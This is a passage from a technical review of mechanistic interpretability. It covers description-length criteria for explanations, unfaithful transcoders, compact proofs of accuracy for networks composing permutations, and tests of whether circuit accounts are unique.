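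With 1,024 pieces and $\alpha = 8$, two separate rank-one pieces take 36 bits to describe when the network uses both, while one merged piece takes 26. When the network uses only one of them, the separate piece takes 18 bits and the merged one still takes 26. Merging therefore shortens the average description if the network uses both on more than 44% of the inputs where it uses either. With $\alpha = 40$, the threshold rises to 80%. Braun and colleagues treat $\alpha$ as a setting that controls the decomposition's resolution. At zero, everything merges into a single piece, which is the original network.

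The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models with a small error, including one whose mechanisms spanned several layers. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) then applied a successor of the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. This produced about 10,000 rank-one pieces that the model ever uses, with an average of 205 active at each token position.

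Bushnaq and colleagues also point out that such a decomposition could score well without describing the network. It could have one piece for every training input, which gives the right output on that input alone, and a last piece that makes the total equal the original parameters. Each input would then need only one piece, and the outputs would be perfect. This is equivalent to the list of answers in the modulo 113 example, but it avoids the 87,000-bit penalty because the measure above counts only the pieces active on each input and barely depends on the total number of pieces.

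They rule out such solutions with an ablation test. If a piece plays no part in the computation on a given input, removing it should not change the output, whether researchers remove it completely or partly, by itself or with other inactive pieces. The invented pieces fail this test because leaving some of them in place would disrupt the output. Since nobody can try every combination, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) tried random ones, and Bushnaq and colleagues search for the most damaging ones.

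Their decomposition only partly passes. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, and 25 after 160 steps. They argue that complete robustness would be too strict, because a thorough search can exploit random noise in parts that the model hardly uses, but they do not know how much robustness is enough. The description also loses accuracy. With only the active pieces in place, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training.

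Bushnaq and colleagues compared their decomposition method with transcoders and found that it gave better predictions for the same number of active parts. That advantage disappeared when they trained all the methods on matching objectives, though the transcoders did worse than the decomposition on objectives they had not been trained on. The researchers also concede that a short list of parameters is not the same as a short description of the computation, and that nobody has a general measure of how simple a computation is.

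### When restructuring a model gives a shorter explanation

Gauderis and colleagues, whose paper appeared at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML 2026, try to include the human reader in the total. They call their approach *compositional interpretability*, because it requires researchers to explain each part separately and to recover the behaviour of the whole from the parts and their connections. An explanation then costs

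$$L(\text{wiring}) + \sum_{\text{parts}} L(\text{part}) + L(\text{interpretation}).$$

The last term is the cost of translating the parts into concepts that people understand. Researchers can compute the other terms from the model.

One example is a small classifier that identifies an animal and its colour from 64 input features. Its description length includes 8 bits for each weight and 16 bits for each box or wire in a diagram of the model.

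| Version of the classifier | Boxes and wires | Weights | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large matrix | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Separate outputs that share a hidden layer | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| Colour output disconnected from the hidden layer | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

Under Gauderis and colleagues' *parsimony criterion*, such restructuring improves the explanation if it saves at least as many bits on wiring and parts as it adds to the interpretation. This follows almost immediately from the definition of the total as a sum. The criterion's practical value depends on the interpretation term, which they do not measure and which varies from reader to reader. They prove that every compression meets the criterion if the code gives shorter descriptions to models that are easier to interpret, but building such a code requires already knowing which models those are.

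Gauderis and colleagues' treatment of accuracy is more immediately useful. They set a limit on the error for each part and look for the shortest explanation within it. In ordinary statistics, some errors are noise, so it makes sense to trade accuracy for a shorter description. A trained network contains no such noise, because researchers can read every weight. The limit prevents an account from making up for a wrong mechanism by saving bits elsewhere.

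### Why a shorter account might be truer

A counting argument gives one reason, beyond convenience, to prefer short accounts. There are about $2^{2001}$ possible rules of at most 2,000 bits, but about $2^{87{,}000}$ possible lists of answers to the modulo 113 problem. If the answers had no pattern, the chance that any of those rules would fit all of them would be less than one in $2^{84{,}000}$. A short rule that fits therefore almost certainly captures a real pattern in the data. This argument doesn't require the world to be simple, but it applies only to the data that the rule covers. If the rule was fitted only to the network's outputs, the network may still produce them in another way.

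Ayonrinde and Jaburi place simplicity among what they call explanatory virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Their framework draws on several accounts of explanation from the philosophy of science. It requires an explanation to be falsifiable and to give a causal mechanism, and then ranks three virtues as the most important for choosing between explanations that qualify:

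- **Simplicity.** This can mean the number of entities, the number of bits, or the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation. The three can rank explanations differently. Counting active SAE features is a measure of the first kind, for example, and it favours feature splitting in cases where counting bits does not.
- **Fruitfulness**, or success on data that nobody had when they formed the explanation.
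- **Being hard to vary.** An explanation has this virtue if no small change improves the logarithm of its accuracy minus its complexity. With both in bits, that quantity is the two-part description length with the sign reversed, so a hard-to-vary explanation is one that no small edit makes shorter overall.

Under the framework, an account is also better if it explains several observations together, which is called unification. For head 10.7, the account "lowers the logits of names" is shorter than "lowers the logits of tokens that earlier layers predict and that have already appeared". But the longer account also covers ordinary text, repeated random tokens and part of the model's self-repair, and the shorter one would need a separate addition for each. Which account is shorter therefore depends on how much behaviour they have to explain.

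Ayonrinde and Jaburi give no formula for combining the virtues, and they call the right measure of simplicity an open question. They think compact proofs, which turn an account into a guarantee about the model's accuracy, are a promising way to test several virtues at once.

### The choice of language

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. *Minimum Description Length and Compositionality*, which applies the principle to grammars, identifies the choice of encoding as the main issue. The same issue arises in the examples above.

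The short rule for addition modulo 113 took 5,400 bits because the list identified each exception separately. The order of the exceptions doesn't matter, so a more efficient code would number every possible set of 255 pairs and send the number of the right set. That lowers the total to about 3,700 bits. The exact rule still has the shorter description at 2,000 bits, but if it had needed 4,500, the choice of code would have determined which description was shorter.

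Gauderis and colleagues say that the particular number of bits assigned to each part in their classifier example matters less than the direction of the result. This holds for the two versions with separate outputs, because the one with the disconnected colour output has fewer boxes, wires and weights. But the rank of the single large matrix depends on the numbers chosen. If each box or wire took 80 bits instead of 16, the matrix would have the shortest description of the three at 2,288 bits, compared with 2,320 for the version with the disconnected colour output.

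Switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes the length of any shortest program by at most the length of a translator between them, a standard result that limits how much the choice of language can matter. A change of language usually won't reverse a difference of 80,000 bits, but it may reverse one of a few hundred. Researchers should therefore choose the language before they compare accounts, and a result is most convincing when one account is shorter under every reasonable encoding.

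### Short replacements that work differently

Even in a fixed language, the shortest description of a layer's behaviour may use a mechanism that the layer does not have. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic that Olah calls very preliminary, demonstrates this with a transcoder. The layer to be explained takes the absolute value of every input separately:

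$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

On random inputs, the transcoder learned almost exactly these two features for every input. Olah then made one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, much more common than the rest. When $p$ made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned an extra feature that activates on $p$ and outputs $p$. The original layer has no such feature and treats $p$ like any other input.

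Sparsity explains the change. The faithful solution needs three active features on $p$, while the memorised one needs only one, which shortens the description of that input by about two thirds under the formula for SAEs. Olah found that memorisation depended on the frequency of $p$ multiplied by the strength of the pressure for sparsity. This pressure makes transcoders easy to read, but here it also caused the transcoder to misrepresent the mechanism.

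The error appears when the input changes slightly. Suppose the memorised feature computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ and adds the result to each of the first three outputs, with no other feature active. On (1, 1, 1) it gives (1, 1, 1), which is correct. On (0.9, 1, 1) the layer gives (0.9, 1, 1), but the transcoder gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), because the memorised feature makes every output depend on all three inputs.

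Olah's proposed remedy uses the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the first three inputs and outputs at $p$, the layer's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the invented transcoder's has ones everywhere. Olah adds a penalty for the squared difference between the two matrices, which is 6 in this case. Computing full Jacobians would be too expensive for a large model, but multiplying both by random vectors $v$ gives the same penalty on average:

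$$\|J_{\text{layer}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\|_F^2 = \mathbb{E}_v\,\|J_{\text{layer}}v - J_{\text{transcoder}}v\|^2,$$

where the entries of $v$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. In terms of the two-part code, the account now has to describe the layer's derivatives as well as its outputs, so memorising $p$ leaves errors to correct.

With the penalty, the memorised feature disappeared, though the features for the first three inputs were still slightly mixed. Olah points out that a transcoder can get around the penalty by creating features with large weights that are barely active, which changes its Jacobian with little loss of sparsity. A perfect match between the two Jacobians may not be desirable either. If a network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, its Jacobian will contain nine small effects that are by-products of superposition. A transcoder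 that copied them would be harder to understand but no more accurate about the mechanism.

Olah distinguishes getting the mechanism wrong from a lack of simplicity. Getting the mechanism wrong makes an account false, whereas unnecessary length makes it harder to understand. That is a good reason to compare lengths only among accounts that have already passed tests of their mechanism.

The toy model can't show how often real transcoders go wrong in this way, but *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that in late layers of Google's Gemma 3 models, transcoders matched the Jacobian less closely than a sparse selection of the layer's own neurons. An ordinary transcoder has to reproduce each layer's output, which limits how far its mechanism can depart from the model's. Cross-layer transcoders are less constrained because their features can write to several later layers. *Cross-Layer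 Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested them on a toy model that computes logical functions in several known steps. The transcoders replaced the chain of steps with a sum of single-step circuits, which matched the model's behaviour but hid the intermediate stages.

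## Turning accounts into proofs: three explanations of networks that multiply group elements

An account can be short and still describe a mechanism that the network doesn't have. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed a test that combines brevity with a check of the network's weights. The researcher turns an account into a program that guarantees a minimum for the network's accuracy. A better account should guarantee a higher minimum, give a faster program, or both. Wu and colleagues applied this test to the dispute over networks that combine permutations, which one team had explained by matrix multiplication and another by cosets.

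### The task and the network

A permutation of five objects moves each object to one of five places, with no two objects ending up in the same place. The notation $x(3) = 5$ means that the permutation $x$ moves the object in place 3 to place 5. There are $5! = 120$ permutations. Doing $y$ first and then $x$ gives the product $xy$, and the order usually matters.

The 120 permutations form the group $S_5$ under this product. A group is a set with an associative rule for combining any two elements into an element of the set, an identity element that changes nothing, and an inverse $x^{-1}$ that undoes each element $x$. The integers modulo 113 under addition are another example.

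The network receives $x$ and $y$ and gives every permutation $z$ a logit, which should be highest for $z = xy$. It has one hidden layer, with 128 neurons in the networks that Wu and colleagues trained:

$$f(z \mid x, y) = c(z) + \sum_{i=1}^{128} u_i(z)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big[l_i(x) + r_i(y)\big].$$

Each neuron therefore amounts to three lists of 120 numbers. Two lists give its response to the left and right inputs, and the third gives its effect on each logit. The bias $c$ doesn't depend on the inputs. A complete account has to explain the lists and why the neurons' combined contributions give the right answer the highest logit.

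### Matrices, cosets and permuted vectors

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) bases its account on *representations*. A representation $\rho$ assigns a matrix to each permutation so that $\rho(x)\rho(y) = \rho(xy)$. A simple example uses five-by-five matrices that rearrange the entries of a vector. These matrices all leave (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged, and removing that direction leaves the four-dimensional *standard representation*. It is irreducible, meaning it doesn't split into smaller representations. Another irreducible representation, the sign, assigns 1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the others.

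On this account, the network works in three steps.

1. It looks up the matrices $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$.
2. Its hidden layer multiplies them to get $\rho(xy)$.
3. It gives each candidate $z$ the score $\mathrm{tr}(\rho(xy)\rho(z^{-1}))$, where the trace $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

For the standard representation, this score is the number of places from which $xy$ and $z$ move the object to the same destination, minus one. The right answer scores 4, and wrong answers score at most 2. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues examined most closely, the scores from the sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Predicting with these scores alone reduced the network's loss by 70%.

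Stander and colleagues noticed instead that the lists $l_i$ and $r_i$ take only a few distinct values. In one of their examples, a neuron helps determine whether $xy$ moves the object in place 5 to place 1. Its right list depends only on $j$, the place to which $y$ moves the object in place 5. Its left list depends only on $k$, the place from which $x$ moves an object to place 1. The product $xy$ moves the object from place 5 to place 1 exactly when $j = k$.

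| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left value if $k$ is this place | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Right value if $j$ is this place | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The two values add up to $2(j - k)$, which is zero exactly when $j = k$. If $y$ moves the object at 5 to 4 and $x$ moves the object at 2 to 1, the sum is 4. The neuron is then active and lowers the logits of one coset, the 24 permutations that move the object at 5 to 1, relative to the rest. The neuron is inactive when $j$ is less than $k$, so a second neuron with the signs reversed has to cover those cases. Whether $xy$ moves the object at 5 to 1 is one of 25 such questions, one for each pair of starting place and destination, and the answers together identify $xy$.

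Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on $S_5$ and 100 on $S_6$, the permutations of six objects. More than 99.2% of the neurons were at least somewhat concentrated on cosets, and most were almost perfectly concentrated. The coset account also explains why the logits follow the traces. If $xy$ and $z$ move the object in a given place to the same destination, they share a coset. A network that counts shared cosets therefore produces nearly the same scores that Chughtai and colleagues found, without multiplying matrices.

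But Wu and colleagues point out that the coset account leaves much of the network unspecified. The two values in the example would cancel in the right cases for any five distinct numbers, including 4, 0.01, 0, −0.01 and −4. With those numbers, the neuron would hardly respond when $j = 3$ and $k = 2$, and the network could easily give the wrong answer. The account also specifies little about the output lists and nothing about the bias.

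Wu and colleagues' own account uses a small set of vectors that the representation permutes. In the four-dimensional space of the standard representation, there are five evenly spaced vectors $b_1, \dots, b_5$ for which $\rho(x)b_j = b_{x(j)}$. For permutations of four objects, the corresponding vectors point to the corners of a tetrahedron. The neuron that asks whether $xy$ moves the object in place $n$ to place $m$ has these lists, up to scale:

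$$l(x) = b_m \cdot \rho(x)a, \qquad r(y) = -a \cdot \rho(y)b_n, \qquad u(z) = -b_m \cdot \rho(z)b_n,$$

where $a$ is a fixed vector. Because the matrices only permute the five vectors, the left value is $a \cdot b_k$ and the right value is $-a \cdot b_j$, with $j$ and $k$ defined as before but for places $n$ and $m$. If $a \cdot b_1, \dots, a \cdot b_5$ are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, this gives the neuron in the table.

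The vector account also specifies how the neurons fit together. The network has neurons for all 25 questions, and they all use the same $a$. Their sum then simplifies to

$$f(z \mid x, y) = \text{constant} - \sum_{n=1}^{5} \mathrm{ReLU}\big[a \cdot b_{x^{-1}(z(n))} - a \cdot b_{y(n)}\big].$$

If $z = xy$, the two terms in each bracket are equal, so the right answer gets no penalty. With the numbers in the table, every wrong answer gets a penalty of at least 2, no matter what $x$ and $y$ are.

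The three accounts are closely related. Wu and colleagues prove that if a list of numbers comes from one irreducible representation and is also constant on cosets, it must have the form that the vector account gives to $l$ and $r$. For a neuron's response to one input, their account therefore combines the two earlier observations. The penalty formula can also take the form

$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(x)\,Z\,\rho(y)\,\rho(z^{-1})\big),$$

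apart from the constant, where $Z$ is a fixed matrix that depends on $a$ and the five vectors. The formula of Chughtai and colleagues is the same but without $Z$. So the network does something close to matrix multiplication, and it does it by comparing numbers that are constant on cosets.

The vector account also explains why networks in the earlier results learn the standard representation much more often than another four-dimensional representation, which multiplies the standard one by the sign. The smallest set of vectors that this other representation permutes has ten members, so a complete circuit for it needs at least 100 neurons, compared with 25 for the standard one.

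### Interventions that gave the same results for a different group

Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions that Stander and colleagues had used to support the coset account, using networks that add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are the whole group and the identity alone, so a network has no useful cosets to learn. The table shows average accuracy over 128 networks for each group.

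| Change to the network | $S_5$ | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the left and right embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of the left embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every intervention has the same kind of effect on both groups, though the effects differ in size, partly because Wu and colleagues trained their networks for less time. Most of the interventions only test whether the network stays accurate after some change. Unlike interchange interventions, they don't involve setting a variable to a particular value and checking for a particular predicted answer, so networks with quite different algorithms can pass them.

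Replacing ReLU with the absolute value also reduced the loss for both groups. Wu and colleagues explain this with the identity $\mathrm{ReLU}(t) = (t + |t|)/2$. In their account of $S_5$, the $t$ terms cancel when the neurons' contributions add up, which leaves half of the absolute value. Using the full absolute value therefore roughly doubles what the neurons add to the logits. If the network already gives the right answers, this raises their probability and lowers the loss. The intervention shows that the $t$ terms cancel, which can happen without cosets.

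*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that networks trained on modular addition use "approximate cosets", which can exist even where exact ones don't. A looser coset account might therefore cover both groups. But the account Stander and colleagues tested requires exact cosets of subgroups, and their interventions could not have shown that it was wrong for addition modulo 53.

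### From an account to a guarantee

Gross and colleagues developed compact proofs on small transformers that output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running such a network on all $64^4$ inputs, about 17 million, proves its exact accuracy but takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations. They found that the networks attend far more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. A proof that used part of this account needed about $2^{25}$ operations and guaranteed an average accuracy of 95.3%. One of the proofs that used more of it needed only $2^{21}$ operations, but its guarantee fell to 70.2%.

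The proof must cover the worst case for whatever an account leaves unexplained. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that sets the unexplained parts to the most damaging values. The researcher can't improve the result by choosing a convenient replacement value, as is possible with the ablations of the IOI circuit. The method measures simplicity by proof length, which grows with the program's running time, rather than by the account's description length.

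For the permutation networks, Wu and colleagues wrote a program, the *verifier*, that takes the network's weights and an account of each neuron. It works in four steps.

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the account exactly. For the vector account, it also checks that the representation really does permute the proposed vectors and that $a$ is the same for every neuron in a circuit.
2. It finds the idealised network's margin, which is how far the right answer's logit exceeds the highest wrong one.
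3. For each pair of inputs, it calculates an upper limit on how much that margin could shrink in the real network, given the differences between the two sets of weights.
4. It counts the pairs for which the margin is larger than the limit. The real network must get these pairs right, so their share is the guaranteed accuracy.

If the margin is 2 and the real weights can reduce it by at most 1.5, the real network's answer must be right. If they can reduce it by up to 2.5, the pair doesn't count toward the guarantee, although the network may still get it right. A false account can therefore lower the guarantee but can't raise it above the true accuracy.

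The vector account implies that the margin is the same for all 14,400 pairs, so in the second step the verifier has to run the idealised network on only one of them. In the third step, the verifier bounds the error in all 120 logits at once instead of calculating each logit. For a group with $|G|$ elements and a network with $m$ neurons, the running time is proportional to $m|G|^2$, compared with $m|G|^3$ for checking every input.

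The coset account requires a different idealised network, in which each neuron's input values are averages over the proposed cosets. The account doesn't determine how strongly a neuron responds outside its coset, so the verifier has to use the weakest response it finds there.

### The guarantees for 100 networks

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on $S_5$ and compared the guarantees.

| Method | Average guarantee | Average time |
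|---|---|---|
| Checking every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | Not reported |
| Vector account, all networks | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Vector account, 55 networks without known deviations | 91.7% | Not reported separately |

The coset account gave no useful guarantee for any network. Its idealised networks had positive margins, but the possible errors were much larger. Leaving out the bias, which the account doesn't mention, made no difference. Wu and colleagues don't report a separate figure for the matrix account, but they say they could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation without in effect checking every input.

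The vector account guaranteed close to 100% accuracy for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others, which gives the average of 50.4%. The 55 networks without known deviations contribute almost all of that average. The verifier was only about three times as fast as checking every input, and that comparison excludes the time needed to find the vectors for each network. On a task this small, the speed matters mainly as a sign that the account has captured some structure.

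Wu and colleagues found two kinds of deviation in the networks with poor guarantees. In some networks, $a$ varies between neurons that should share it, so the margin varies between pairs of inputs. These networks also have higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training stopped at a poor solution. Other networks lack neurons for some of the pairs of vectors. If no neuron tests whether $xy$ moves the object from 5 to 1, nothing penalises a candidate for wrongly making that move. Wu and colleagues suspect that such a network approximates the full sum from the pairs it has, but they have not shown this.

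The 91.7% therefore partly reflects a choice made after seeing which guarantees failed, and 50.4% is the better measure of how well the account covers these networks. The deviations were more common for other groups, affecting 48% of the networks trained on permutations of four objects and 78% of those trained on $A_5$, the group of 60 even permutations of five objects. The method also failed to give meaningful limits on the networks' loss, which depends on their confidence as well as their accuracy.

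A high guarantee is strong evidence for an account, because the verifier has checked the idealised network against the real weights. Wu and colleagues warn that an empty guarantee is much weaker evidence against one. The guarantee depends on how the account is translated into a program, and another translation might need fewer pessimistic assumptions. The coset account's 0% guarantee therefore doesn't refute what it says about individual neurons. The vector account adds a description of how the neurons combine, but only for about half of the networks. Nobody yet has a complete account of the others, although they also solve the task.

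### Later theory about the same task

Two later papers address why training produces these neurons. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) study networks that square their activations instead of using ReLU and that train on every pair of inputs. Using an approximation to the loss that is accurate for small logits, they prove that training almost always leaves each neuron with a single irreducible representation, or a pair of conjugate ones. The matrix describing each of the neuron's three lists then has rank one, and the matrix for the output list is proportional to the product of the other two. Wu and colleagues had observed both properties in their ReLU networks.

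In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) extend the task to longer products and prove that two-layer networks with polynomial activations learn one irreducible representation at a time if they start from very small weights. This also supports the part of the vector account that came from Chughtai and colleagues. The evidence for cosets is less general. He and colleagues show that, for groups in which the order of multiplication doesn't matter, the neurons spread evenly around a circle instead of settling on a few vectors. The small sets of vectors in the $S_5$ networks may therefore depend on the group or on the ReLU activation.

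### Obstacles to proofs about larger models

The main difficulty is that worst-case errors accumulate. Suppose 100 neurons each differ from an account by 0.1. If the errors have random signs, their sum will typically be around 1, but a proof that doesn't use information about the signs has to allow for 10. Gross and colleagues had this problem when they simplified three matrices in their transformer separately. Each simplification caused only a small error, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel, and suggest that researchers may have to replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens.

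Researchers have also had to write a new proof by hand for each kind of model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to automate this with a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that describes several layers with one set of features. The proof treats each neuron as if only one feature affected it and counts the other features' influence as error. In a language model with 33 million parameters, the strongest feature accounted for an average of only 30% of the total influence on a neuron. Penalizing the other features' influence during training raised this to 80% but increased the crosscoder's reconstruction error by about 20%. The method gave useful bounds for single MLP layers, but not for a whole model.

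Other researchers prove narrower claims. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) used an automated solver to check a circuit for closing quotation marks in a model the size of GPT-2. The solver confirmed that the circuit did what the account required on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed set, which gives no guarantee for other prompts. Somani had also removed the model's normalisation steps and replaced the circuit's attention heads with short programs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) searches for circuits with guarantees that cover continuous ranges of inputs, but the verification tools it depends on are still too limited for state-of-the-art models.

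## Checking whether other accounts would have passed the same tests

Researchers can rarely prove an account of a large model, so most accounts rest on ablations, interventions or short descriptions. A passed test favours an account over its rival only if the result would have been unlikely had the rival been true. Suppose A and B are rivals, and a test gives the result that A predicts. By Bayes' theorem,

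$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{result})}{P(B \mid \text{result})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid A)}{P(\text{result} \mid B)}.$$

If accounts A and B were equally likely before the test, and the result had a probability of 95% under A and 90% under B, the odds are now only 19 to 18 in favour of A. If the probability under B had been 5%, the odds would be 19 to 1.

Researchers seldom know these probabilities, but three checks give a rough idea of how easy a test is to pass:

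1. Search for other circuits, algorithms or alignment maps that pass the same test.
2. Run the test on random circuits of the same size.
3. Repeat the analysis with other random seeds and other reasonable settings.

**Non-identifiability** means that several incompatible accounts satisfy the same criteria. The term comes from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely.

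### Listing every account of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues ran the first check exhaustively, searching in two directions, on a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

The first search started from circuits. It tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network and running what was left, and 85 circuits gave the right answer on every input. For each of these, it worked through the layers and listed every logic gate that a neuron's activations could represent, given the gates already assigned to the neurons before it. A circuit had 535.8 complete interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543 across all 85. The numbers are so large because the choices multiply. For example, if three neurons in a layer can each be read in two ways, the layer has eight interpretations.

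In the second search, the researchers started from two algorithms, each a formula for XOR, and looked for neurons that could hold each formula's intermediate steps. They found 159 alignment maps with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, including some for each formula. They did not need the unrestricted maps that can make any account pass.

As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect maps rose from 8 to 3,700. These are underestimates because the search covered only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect map.

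The number of accounts per gate fell as networks had to compute more gates at once, up to four, with no clear change from four to six. Méloux and colleagues had expected a fall, because a network with more to do should use its neurons more efficiently. Language models learn many tasks, which might reduce the number of accounts for each behaviour, but they are also much larger.

A network that tells handwritten zeros from ones is too large for a full search, so the researchers searched only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. But these full circuits could all share the same first half, so they aren't necessarily very different explanations.

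The XOR totals also partly reflect the rules of the search. Apart from noise, XOR has only four inputs, so an account has few chances to fail. The search also required every variable to be yes-or-no. Allowing three values, which would suit neurons such as P, would probably remove some of the 45,543 interpretations, but it would not remove disagreements over which neurons are involved.

### Why the sparsest account is not enough

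Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the sparsest circuit, the one with the fewest parts, could not single out one explanation in their experiments. They ask whether a researcher should reject an entirely different account because it has one extra node. One node adds only a few bits to a circuit's description, so a slightly different way of counting could reverse the choice. Sparsity also can't distinguish between interpretations of the same circuit, since they have the same parts.

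A researcher can list every subset of a small group of neurons, but not every circuit in a language model. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, did this with models from three families. One question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer "Scar", a model may first have to work out that the main character is Simba. Yavuz picked 12 MLP neurons and copied their activations from a run on "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" into a run on the longer question. The models then preferred "Simba".

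Across all the questions, copying the 12 neurons switched the preference to the intermediate answer in 10 of 11 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 for Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 for Gemma-3-1B. Copying 12 random neurons never switched it. But when Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group, copying a few neurons was usually enough. On the Lion King question, the smallest successful subsets had four, eight and seven neurons in the three models. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group worked, two subsets with no neurons in common each switched the preference on its own.

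Such alternatives were more common when the model was less confident. They existed in 13 of 15 cases where the right answer's logit led by less than 4, and in 4 of 13 where it led by more, although Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results. The neurons' effects also roughly added up, so two separate subsets may each carry enough of one signal to determine the answer. The experiment therefore shows that neurons can be sufficient for an answer without being necessary, but not that the models contain two different algorithms.

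### Random circuits of the same size

In another experiment, Yavuz asked Qwen3-0.6B which of two cities was a country's capital. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the selected neurons had a similar effect on rephrased and new questions. These results fit the account that the neurons hold the answer, but they also fit the account that the neurons supply a constant the model depends on. Replacing the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions supported the second account. It changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same on every question. The neurons supply something close to a constant, and Yavuz found no evidence that they carry information about any particular city.

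The random neurons were a poor control for that conclusion. Yavuz had selected the 12 neurons for their large effects, so they unsurprisingly had larger effects than the random ones. The comparison showed that these neurons matter more than most, but testing an account of what they hold requires a control in which only the content changes. For features, a similar check is to train SAEs on a network with random weights.

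A circuit can also easily outscore random circuits and still fail to reproduce the full model's behavior. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) studied a model of the fruit fly's visual system whose wiring comes from a map of real fly neurons. Eight of its cell types, known as T4 and T5 cells, respond to motion in particular directions. Dhawan kept only the 32 cell types that anatomists assign to the motion pathways and checked how many of the eight still responded much as they do in the full model. In 35 of 50 trained copies of the model, this anatomical set scored higher than all 20 random sets of the same size. The random sets were easy to beat because nearly all of them scored zero. The anatomical set met Dhawan's standard of six out of eight in only 4 copies.

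One test in the same study was too easy. Dhawan looked for small sets of connections that reproduce the model's response to moving patterns when averages replace the signals on all the other connections. When the averages came from the same pattern, the search succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections. Only 3 of those 16 sets contained any path from the light receptors to the output. The others could pass without one because the replacement values carried information about the pattern into the network. When Dhawan used zeros instead, the search found no set of up to 60 connections that passed in any of the ten copies tested.

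### Repeating one analysis 15,840 times

Mahale applied the third check to indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, to test whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would reach the same conclusion. Mahale took every setting from published work and combined them: six ways of scoring connections, seven kinds of ablation, several ways of altering the sentences, four output measures, three size thresholds, two kinds of prompt and five random samples of prompts. Mahale fixed the plan before the main run.

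A program turned each circuit into a statement about whether early, middle or late layers dominate and how widely the circuit spreads over the model's components. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 gave a statement, and in the rest no circuit met the size rule. Random pairs of statements differed 73.2% of the time. With nine possible statements, that figure could not have gone much above 89%. The most common statement (41.1%) was that early layers dominate and the circuit spreads widely. The next (28.5%) was that late layers dominate and the circuit is sparse.

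Rerunning the analysis with other seeds would have revealed almost none of this disagreement, because holding the random sample fixed lowered its rate by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Fixing the output measure had the largest effect of any setting, but still left 59.4% disagreement. Choosing the setting that gives the highest faithfulness doesn't solve the problem, because the circuit with the higher faithfulness score sometimes reproduces the model less well.

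Much of the disagreement comes from comparing large circuits with small ones. Mahale therefore removed size from the statement, leaving only the dominant layers, and compared circuits with the same number of connections. The share of pairs that disagreed fell to 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random circuits of equal size, so the discovered circuits do contain information about where the behaviour takes place.

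That advantage over random circuits depends on size, as the results for the fuller statement show:

| Connections in the circuit | Discovered circuits that disagree | Random circuits that disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 34% | 66% |
| 200 | 51% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% |

A random circuit of 1,000 connections touches every head and MLP layer in the model, so random circuits of that size always lead to the same statement. Agreement between analysts is therefore evidence of a real finding only if random circuits of the size they studied would have led to different statements.

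### Different circuits that do the same job

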